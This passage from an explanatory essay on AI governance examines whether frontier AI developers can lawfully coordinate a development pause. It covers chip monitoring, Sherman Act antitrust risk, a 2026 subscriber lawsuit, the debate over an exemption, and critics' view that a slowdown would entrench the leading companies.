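Governments could also monitor the leading companies by counting their chips. This would partly make up for the missing price signal, though it wouldn't show whether a company was using its chips to train a new model or serve customers.

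Restricting chips can also conflict with the assurance argument. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm slows down only after catching up. A government that restricts chips to keep a rival country from catching up gives that country little reason to join an agreement. Chip controls can therefore give American companies time to slow down while making a wider agreement harder to reach.

### Why antitrust law threatens a private pause

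Governments made the OPEC and tin agreements themselves. An agreement among American AI developers would be private, and section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits and harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

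Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause as per se illegal. Even under the rule of reason, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

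The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. A company that decides alone to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. A formal agreement is the riskiest option. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help prove in court that an agreement exists. The lysine cartel's scorecards, for example, helped sustain the cartel but also became evidence against it.

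On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement by AI company employees as a sign of earlier coordination.

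The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The case therefore depends largely on whether several chief executives formed an agreement by publicly endorsing a slower pace. If such statements can lead to a lawsuit, detailed private talks seem even riskier.

### The debate over an exemption

In his first essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

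Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thinks the companies want barriers against new competitors, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption because the companies could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

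Supporters of legal protection argue that legal uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for safe harbours covering work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning rules that define what companies may do without legal risk. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. But sharing test results or warnings is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it does not limit anyone's output.

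For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters assessing a planned collaboration in advance. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

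Guidance would not fully protect an agreement to pause. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Texas oil companies were in a similar position when the state limited their output. Antitrust law makes a private agreement harder but gives developers a reason to seek a public one, which would also be easier to enforce. But passing such a law would be politically difficult. In June Felstead considered it the least likely remedy in the near term, and in September President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation.

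### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics doubt that the motive differs from a cartel's. In *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols thinks the large American companies may hope to stop smaller domestic rivals from catching up. A slowdown could also help OpenAI save money on research. The writer Cory Doctorow suspects the industry of exaggerating the danger of recent incidents.

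A company can want both safety and higher profit, so a commercial benefit does not prove that the danger is invented. The terms of a slowdown are more informative than the motives of those who propose it. If only the leaders slow down, smaller rivals can catch up. If a law also holds back companies well behind the frontier, or requires audits that only large companies can afford, it protects the leaders' position. Ferguson's objection is therefore stronger against rules that burden small developers than against a limit that applies only to the most capable models.
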